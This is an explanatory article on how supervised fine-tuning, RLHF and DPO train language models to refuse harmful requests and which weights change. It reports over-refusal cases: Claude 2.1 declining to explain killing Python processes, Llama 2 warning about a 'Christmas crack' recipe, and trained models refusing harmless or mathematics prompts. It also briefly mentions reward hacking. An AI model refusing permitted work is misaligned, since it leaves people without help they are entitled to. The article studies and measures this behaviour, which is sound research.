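# How RLHF and DPO Install Refusals, and Which Weights They Change

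## What refusal training is, and three ways a weight can matter

Refusal training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, will usually decline to help with a violent crime. Developers show the model examples of refusals, or reward it for declining, until declining becomes its most likely response to such requests. They do not program refusals as explicit rules.

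Here, a refusal is a response that declines a request because answering it would cause harm. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses almost the same standard, counting responses that explicitly reject a request because of its harmful or unethical implications. A response that says the answer is unknown to the model is not a refusal.

Refusal training can lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Claude 2.1, Anthropic's 2023 model. A user asked how to kill all the Python processes on a server ("kill" is the usual term for stopping a program), and the model apologised and declined to advise on harming processes. Lambert attributes such cases more to the developers' choice of data and the deployed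 product's settings than to the training method.

The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF fits a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to human comparisons of responses, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Developers usually let both methods change all of the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. Zong and colleagues suspect that safety alignment is not spread across the whole network, partly because later training can weaken refusals so easily. They observe that it is "often treated as a distributed property of the entire network", and that view is easy to reach when training can change every weight.

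### Inside a transformer

A language model is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A current model has billions of them, arranged in rectangular tables, or matrices. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers called a vector.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each token's vector as a running total that passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). The smaller models that Zong and colleagues study have 28 and 32.

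Each layer has two main blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. At every token it computes how relevant that token and each earlier one are, takes a mixture of their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the current vector. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors write "feed-forward network") then processes each position separately. In its simplest form it computes

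$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of weights, and $g$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number by itself. There is a helpful way to read this formula, which Ferrando and colleagues take from earlier work. Each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ acts as a detector for some pattern, and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the block adds to the total when that pattern is present. One can imagine a detector for talk of explosives, with a matching row that makes an apology more likely. Whether real models contain anything so tidy is a matter for experiment.

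Activations are the numbers the layers compute as they process a particular request. They change from one request to the next, while the weights stay the same.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

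Suppose a model can start its reply to a harmful request with only two words, "Sure", which has a score of 1, and "Sorry", which has a score of 3. Their probabilities are 12% and 88%. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. A refusal is therefore generated one token at a time, like any other text, and no weight is labeled "refuse".

### The order of training, and where refusals enter

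In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may respond with the same question about Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. This is further training to imitate example responses, and it turns the base model into something that answers questions. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, training lowers a number called the loss:

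$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities, $\theta$ for all its weights, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the response before token $t$. The first token of an example refusal contributes 3.9 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 2%, and 0.1 if the model gives it 90%.

At this stage, developers mix harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, into the general training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which the model often responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts when these examples made up only about 5% of the data.

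RLHF or DPO comes next. Both start from a model that has been through SFT and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model, from which they penalise departure. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $P$ puts probability where $Q$ has little. Penalizing it restrains what the model is likely to write but does not directly constrain any individual weight.

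At this stage the model learns to refuse from comparisons between responses. When a prompt is harmful, the preferred response refuses and the rejected one complies. When a prompt is harmless but looks dangerous, the preferred response can be the one that complies. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for the whole training sequence, using roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Many recipes now add a last round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so the clearest evidence comes from open models.

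OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the most open language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of the model's training data, which includes about 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO. Two safety datasets, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, appear in both stages. Together they supply 60,330 of the SFT examples (just under 3%) and 14,240 of the DPO pairs (about 9%). *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, gives safety scores after SFT, after DPO and for the final model. The scores largely measure how often the model refuses harmful prompts.

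The stages do not contribute equally. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often released versions of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. For the version that answers without long reasoning, the rate was 3.0% after SFT, rose after DPO, and fell only to 3.9% after the final round of reinforcement learning. These results cover one model family, and the rate of unsafe answers does not exactly track the rate of refusals. Still, they suggest that comparing a model before and after DPO could miss most of its refusal behavior, which may already be present before DPO.

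The other examples in the training data matter as much as the refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses safety data in both SFT and DPO, and adds short harmless requests that keep the wording of harmful ones where it sounds natural. Without these, nearly every short request in the safety data would be paired with a refusal, and a model could learn to refuse short requests.

The usual order has exceptions. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) puts safety material into the final window of pretraining for one branch of a model, then gives every branch identical SFT and DPO. The safety branch ends up slightly less capable, and since the later stages were the same for all branches, the difference must come from pretraining.

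### Gradients, and why every weight is free to move

All these stages adjust weights by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved a little. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples.

The probability of "Sorry" depends on the final scores, the scores depend on what every layer has added to the running total, and each layer's addition depends on the weights in its matrices. Changing almost any weight therefore changes the loss at least slightly, so almost every weight has a non-zero gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found non-zero gradients for about 99% of weights at each step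 in five open models with between half a billion and seven billion weights. Their models were learning mathematics, not refusal, but the same reasoning applies to refusal training.

By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 70% of the weights in one model stayed unchanged throughout its reinforcement learning. The study used weights stored in a coarse number format, which may explain part of the disagreement.

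Full-parameter training allows every weight to be updated, though some may end up unchanged. It is the default because the gradient gives a direction for nearly every weight, and nobody knows beforehand which ones to leave out. Mukherjee and colleagues add another reason, which is that developers often assume a large change in behaviour requires a large change in the weights.

How far a weight moves during training depends on the optimiser and on the number format used to store the weight. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses them to make steps of roughly similar size whether the raw gradients are large or small. Most models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits, so a very small step can be rounded away.

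### Trainable, changed, responsible

Someone who calls refusal training a "whole-parameter update" may mean any of three things. The first is that all weights are trainable, which depends on how the developer set up the run. The second is that most weights change, which one can check by comparing the stored values before and after training. The third and strongest claim is that most weights are responsible for refusal, which requires an experiment on the model's behaviour to establish.

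An invented example shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. The model in this example has six weights and does nothing except decide whether to refuse. It adds up the weights of the signals present in a request to get a total $s$, then refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. It stores each weight to one decimal place.

| Signal | Weight before training | Weight after training |
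|---|---|---|
| Harmful topic | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Question mark | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Greeting | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Long request | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Capital letters | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Baseline (always present) | −3.0 | −3.0 |

All six weights were trainable, and we assume that all six received gradients. Four of the updates were too small for the number format to record, so only the question-mark and harmful-topic weights changed. Training raises the probability of refusal from 9% to 98% for a harmful request that shows every signal, but leaves it at 6% for the same request on a harmless topic. Restoring the old question-mark weight leaves refusal of the harmful request at 98%, while restoring the old harmful-topic weight instead lowers it to 10%. The harmful-topic weight therefore accounts for nearly all of the new behaviour.

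Whether a weight counts as changed depends on the number format. During training, developers commonly keep a precise 32-bit copy of the weights alongside the bf16 copy used for computation. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the two on a 30-billion-weight model and found that an average update altered more than 99% of the weights in the 32-bit copy and about 0.6% in the bf16 copy. Update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after training, and researchers disagree on how to measure it. Mukherjee and colleagues count two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls such a fixed tolerance unreliable because it can overstate or understate the share.

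Determining whether a weight is "responsible" for refusals is harder still. Zong and colleagues test this by copying chosen weights from a model that refuses into a sibling of the same architecture that does not, then counting the refusals that transfer. This transplant finds weights that account for the difference between the two models, but a weight can matter even if it is the same in both. In the toy model, for example, some part has to detect harmful topics. If pretraining built that part and refusal training left it unchanged, transplanting it would have no effect, yet deleting it would end the refusals.

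### Edits that hold something fixed

One alternative to full-parameter training is a localized edit, which changes only weights chosen in advance, such as one layer or one matrix, and keeps every other weight fixed at its old value. The transplants are localized edits. For example, when Zong and colleagues copy only the attention matrices, the receiving model keeps its own MLP weights. Full-parameter training may also end up changing few weights, but nobody chose that outcome.

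A low-rank adapter (LoRA) holds all the original weights fixed. Beside a frozen matrix $W$ it places two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, trains only those, and has the model compute with

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, and it limits how many independent directions the change can have. The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W$, so every entry of $W'$ can differ from the original even though training doesn't change $W$ itself. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues found that full-parameter reinforcement learning tends to leave most stored weights unchanged, but that the changes it does make have nearly the highest rank possible.

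## Llama 2-Chat: refusals installed by reinforcement learning from human feedback

By the end of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had both shown that RLHF could change how a large language model behaves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with example responses and output rankings from 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The effect on harmful text was modest, with the InstructGPT models producing about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language.

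Anthropic trained for harmlessness more directly, using two datasets that its researchers later described in *Constitutional AI* (2022). For one, crowdworkers compared responses for helpfulness. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmless of two. A model trained on both datasets was significantly more harmless than one trained on the helpfulness data alone. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their models weekly with new comparisons. They also found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

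Meta built on this work for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The models are old now, but *Llama 2* (2023) describes their refusal training in unusual detail, including the learning rates and the reward formula.

### Safety examples and human comparisons

Human annotators wrote the first refusals. They wrote prompts that they expected to draw an unsafe response, then wrote the response the model should give. The prompts covered crime, hateful or self-destructive behaviour, and advice that calls for a professional, such as medical advice. Meta instructed annotators to address any immediate danger, explain the risks, and offer further information where possible, rather than simply refuse. Meta mixed these examples into its general SFT data, which came to 27,540 examples.

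Meta stopped collecting safety examples after a few thousand because the model was already writing safe responses that were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta then had annotators compare responses, which required them to recognise a good refusal rather than write one.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose one, and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. In the safety comparisons, annotators chose the safer response and also labeled each one safe or unsafe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Of the remaining pairs, 18% had one safe and one unsafe response, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe ones. Most of the safety comparisons therefore taught the reward model to rank two safe responses, or two unsafe ones, rather than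 to tell safe from unsafe.

Meta gathered about 1.4 million helpfulness and safety comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It drew new responses from the latest models for each batch, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the language model writes responses unlike those in earlier comparisons.

### Two reward models and a rule for choosing between them

A reward model at Meta started as a copy of the chat model. Meta replaced the final matrix with one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To fit that number to the comparisons, Meta used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that one option beats another:

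$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with one addition:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is zero when the annotator saw almost no difference between the responses and larger when the preference was strong. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss without a margin is 0.13, so further training changes the scores little. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

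Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals can conflict. In one example from *Llama 2*, a clear explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, a refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

The safety model agreed with annotators on 94% of the pairs where they saw a significant difference, but on only 55% where they saw almost none. Meta added a second term to the model's loss to train it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. At a threshold of 0.5, this raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 73% to 90%.

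With two scores for every response, Meta needed a rule for combining them. It tagged the prompts in its dataset that might elicit unsafe responses and then used

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. The 0.15 threshold is a safety net for prompts that nobody tagged. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that fell below it really were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The tags therefore did much of the work.

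Under this rule, a curt refusal of a harmless prompt that happens to be tagged isn't penalized for being unhelpful, because the reward for tagged prompts ignores helpfulness. If the prompt is untagged, a needless refusal usually gets a low helpfulness score.

### One harmful request, from prompt to weight update

During reinforcement learning, Meta maximised the average of

$$R = \tilde{R}_c - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

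over prompts from its dataset and responses from the model. $\tilde{R}_c$ is the chosen score after some rescaling, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the reference model. The penalty keeps training stable. It also discourages reward hacking, in which a model finds odd text that the reward model scores highly and people don't like. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the larger two.

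The early versions of Llama 2-Chat used a simpler method called rejection sampling. The 70-billion-weight model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones as if they were SFT examples. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on these responses, so they learned some of their refusals by imitating the large model. Later versions added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from bad responses as well as good ones.

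In one of Meta's examples, an early SFT version of the model was asked to write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, and it did. PPO has to train the model to refuse such requests. The table follows this request through one PPO update for two possible responses. The scores are invented, but the formulas and $\beta$ are Meta's.

| Step | Writes the email | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score $R_s$ (the prompt has a tag) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
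| Log-odds, $\log\frac{R_s}{1-R_s}$ | −2.94 | 2.94 |
| Rescaled (batch mean 1, standard deviation 2) | −1.97 | 0.97 |
| Penalty: 0.01 × divergence of 2 or 10 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Final reward | −1.99 | 0.87 |
| Advantage, if the expected reward was −0.5 | −1.49 | 1.37 |

The log-odds undo the squashing of scores into the range from 0 to 1, and the rescaling keeps rewards at a size where the KL penalty still matters. The refusal pays a larger penalty because the reference model would seldom have written it, but the penalty is small next to the difference in safety scores. The advantage $A$ is the reward minus what PPO expected for this prompt. PPO then maximises, for every token $t$ of the response,

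$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. If the model refused, $A$ is positive and the update makes each token of the refusal more likely. If it wrote the email, $A$ is negative and each token of the email becomes less likely. The clip limits how far one batch of responses can take the model. If "cannot" had a probability of 0.30, for example, this response stops pushing it up once it passes 0.36.

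The optimiser then updates the weights by gradient descent, as in SFT. Meta used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the initial rate in SFT. Each PPO iteration split 512 responses into batches of 64, giving eight steps, and Meta ran 200 to 400 iterations, or 1,600 to 3,200 steps in total. The reward models take only text as input, and nothing in the reward refers to a layer, matrix or weight, so the gradient alone determines where in the network the changes occur.

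The final version of Llama 2-Chat declines to write the scam email. Its response begins "I cannot fulfill your request", explains why such emails are unethical, and offers other help.

Meta also used context distillation on risky prompts. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before the prompt, collected the model's response, and trained the model to give the same response without the instruction. This sometimes made good responses vaguer or turned them into needless refusals, so Meta kept the response generated with the instruction only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original response.

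### What more safety data did

To see how safety data affects a model, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. *Llama 2* presents this as a test of data in the RLHF stage, but Meta trained each version from the pretrained model using the SFT procedure. The results therefore show the effect of the data mix and can't show what PPO adds.

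Average safety scores rose as the share of safety data grew, and the worst responses gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness scores stayed about the same, which Meta suggests is because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data.

The model's behaviour changed on a narrow set of prompts, but the average did not show it. Meta trained a classifier to detect refusals and used it to measure over-refusal on two sets of harmless prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, over-refusal rose from 0.006% (one case) to 0.05% (eight cases). On 210 borderline prompts, which Meta had designed to look dangerous but be harmless, it rose from 15% to 27%. For example, the model responded to a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, with a warning about crack cocaine.

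The safety reward model sometimes gave these errors higher scores than acceptable replies, so it could not have caught them all. In one test, the prompt asks the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, then invites her out for a slice. The version trained with half the safety data plays along, but the version trained with all of it declines and objects to the word "abomination". From the first reply to the second, the safety score rises from 0.44 to 0.70 and the helpfulness score falls from 0.81 to 0.04. Since Meta used the same kind of reward model to grade the six versions, some of the measured gain in safety may be needless caution.

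### Why harmless requests set off refusals

*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors, over-refusal and under-refusal. A model under-refuses when it answers a harmful request. Making a model more cautious usually reduces under-refusal but increases over-refusal, because harmful and harmless requests share many words.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of harmful requests, as well as to alarming words. If the training data pairs a refusal with "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", the loss rewards the model for refusing the whole sentence. Nothing in the example indicates that "fake testimonial" is the problem and that "can you help me" and "create a video" are fine. The paper calls harmless cues that become linked to refusal "refusal triggers".

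To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to keep only its harmless content, and checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. They then trained a variant of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 that rarely refuses. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After SFT on harmful requests and refusals alone, it refused every rewritten request. When harmless requests with helpful answers made up most of the loss, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details, which is consistent with the model having learned to react to those details.

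Llama 2-Chat showed a milder form of the same pattern before Xue and colleagues trained it further. The 7-billion-parameter version refused 22% of the rewritten requests and 3% of the loosest paraphrases.

The theory suggests training on the rewritten requests, with helpful answers, as a remedy. The table gives the results for the Llama 3 variant. "Generic" training used about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests alongside the refusals, and "matched" training used only 248 requests built from the triggers.

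| Share of requests | Before training | Generic | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM-8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refused: harmless but alarming (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Answered: harmful (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched data helped a great deal for its size but slightly reduced safety. On all five sets of harmless requests, this model still refused more often than before training, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings over-refusal below that level. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has also had much cruder training than any commercial system, so the effects may differ in size under a recipe like Meta's. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses vague or evasive responses. Still, the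 results support the use of harmless look-alikes, as in *How I Aligned Your Model*.

### The first few tokens

Refusals from Llama 2-Chat tend to start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-weight version 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's 7-billion-weight Gemma began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

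They then measured where in a response the trained model differs from its base model. They paired each request with a harmful answer and, at every token of that answer, computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training thus mainly changed how a response to a harmful request begins, which helps explain why refusals can be fragile.

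Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People who write SFT examples refuse from the first word, so the examples never show a response that starts badly and then recovers. In RLHF, the reward models score responses the model itself writes. Early in training, some of its responses to the scam request contain a scam email, and a low reward can make that text less likely. Once nearly every response starts with "I cannot", almost no such text is left to penalise, and the model's probabilities for the later parts of the email barely change.

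This finding concerns token positions in the response, not locations in the network. Every layer contributes to every token, so a change that shows up mainly in the first few tokens could come from a handful of weights or from billions.

Later work suggests that the concentration is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training pairs in stages. Over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe responses, the staged version suppressed the unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Standard DPO therefore already had some effect on these later tokens, and staging the training pairs strengthened it.

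A model may still represent harm internally well past the point in a response where safety training has much effect on its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports experiments that read the model's activations at different points in a harmful response. The signal that the text was harmful became clearer as the response went on, but it was easy to read only at certain tokens, chiefly those that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, which the experimenters inserted partway through the response. The signal was much weaker at the response's ordinary words.

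### From refusals to safe completions

Other methods differ from Meta's in where the training signal comes from or what it rewards. Human comparisons are expensive, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels of harmful outputs with a written list of principles. According to Chang and colleagues, the model critiques and revises its own responses, and SFT trains it on the revisions. Reinforcement learning then uses preferences that an AI generates. Safe RLHF keeps human comparisons but trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. It then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, whereas Meta switched between helpfulness and safety scores.

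OpenAI moved towards written policies as well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two of its earlier methods. Rule-based rewards break a content policy into clauses and give the model feedback on each. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, teaches the model to reason about the policy before it answers. Researchers add the policy to the prompt, record the model's reasoning and answer, discard the unsafe examples, and train the model to produce the rest without the policy in the prompt. Meta's context distillation also removed the instruction from the prompt before training, but its instruction was only one line long.

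These methods can still leave the model with two options, to comply or to refuse. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem using two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded malicious, although the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead of the request. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the final reward is their product:

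$$r = h \cdot s$$

In OpenAI's version, a severe violation has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, however helpful it is. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as safer alternatives and clear reasons for declining, so the model can get a higher reward even when it must not answer. To use invented scores, a bare refusal is safe but might have a helpfulness of only 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a legitimate alternative might reach 0.6. Under Meta's rule, helpfulness had no effect on the reward for a tagged prompt.

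Yuan and colleagues tested this with two models similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The two had the same architecture, pretraining data, post-training recipe and amount of safety training. They differed only in whether the safety training taught refusals or safe completions. The researchers gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, sampled four responses to each, and had a reasoning model grade them.

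The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, they scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives bare refusals the lowest score and gives credit for safety advice and alternatives, which the new reward encourages. The model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably less severe, since its unsafe responses were generally less harmful than the other model's.

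Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model wrote each response. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. Yuan and colleagues also report that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, but those models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence that the new reward caused the improvement.

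## Direct preference optimisation on refusal pairs: where it works and where it fails

DPO does not need the two reward models or the steady supply of new responses from the model in training that Meta's recipe required. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same KL-penalised objective and turns it into a loss that a developer can compute from a fixed set of comparisons.

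### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is to find the model $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's responses, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximum into a minimum:

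$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The next step is to define a new distribution over responses:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. We can write the quantity to minimise as $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence has its minimum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best model under this objective. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

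Suppose the reference model has only two responses to a harmful request, and refuses 20% of the time. The refusal earns a reward of 0.3, compliance earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The refusal's factor is $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^{3}$, or about 20.1, so its weight is $0.2 \times 20.1 = 4.02$. Compliance has a factor of 1, so its weight stays at 0.80. $Z$ is the sum of the two weights, 4.82, so the best model refuses $4.02/4.82$, or 83%, of the time.

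A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which Meta also used, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains involves only probabilities that the two models can supply. The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred response wins:

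$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(M), \qquad M = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_0(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_0(y_r|x)}$$

As before, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $M$ is the margin, which changes throughout training, unlike the fixed margin $m$ in Meta's reward-model loss. Each of the two terms in $M$ acts as a reward, which researchers call the implicit reward. It is positive when the model being trained gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does.

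DPO and RLHF therefore aim for the same best model, but RLHF with PPO trains on scored responses sampled from the current model, while DPO in its usual form trains only on the responses in its dataset.

### What each part of the gradient does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\;\sigma(-M)\;\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big]$$

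and the optimiser moves the weights in the opposite direction. The bracket combines a push that makes the preferred response more likely with a push that makes the rejected one less likely.

The factor $\sigma(-M)$ weights each pair. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response, 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, and close to 0 when the reward is much higher for the preferred response. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

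The factor $\beta$ scales the whole update and determines how far the probabilities must move to reach a given margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments, a margin of 1 requires the log-probabilities to move apart by 10. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference before the pair's weight in the update falls close to zero.

### What the original tests measured

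Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion weights. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary over a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary in 58% of cases.

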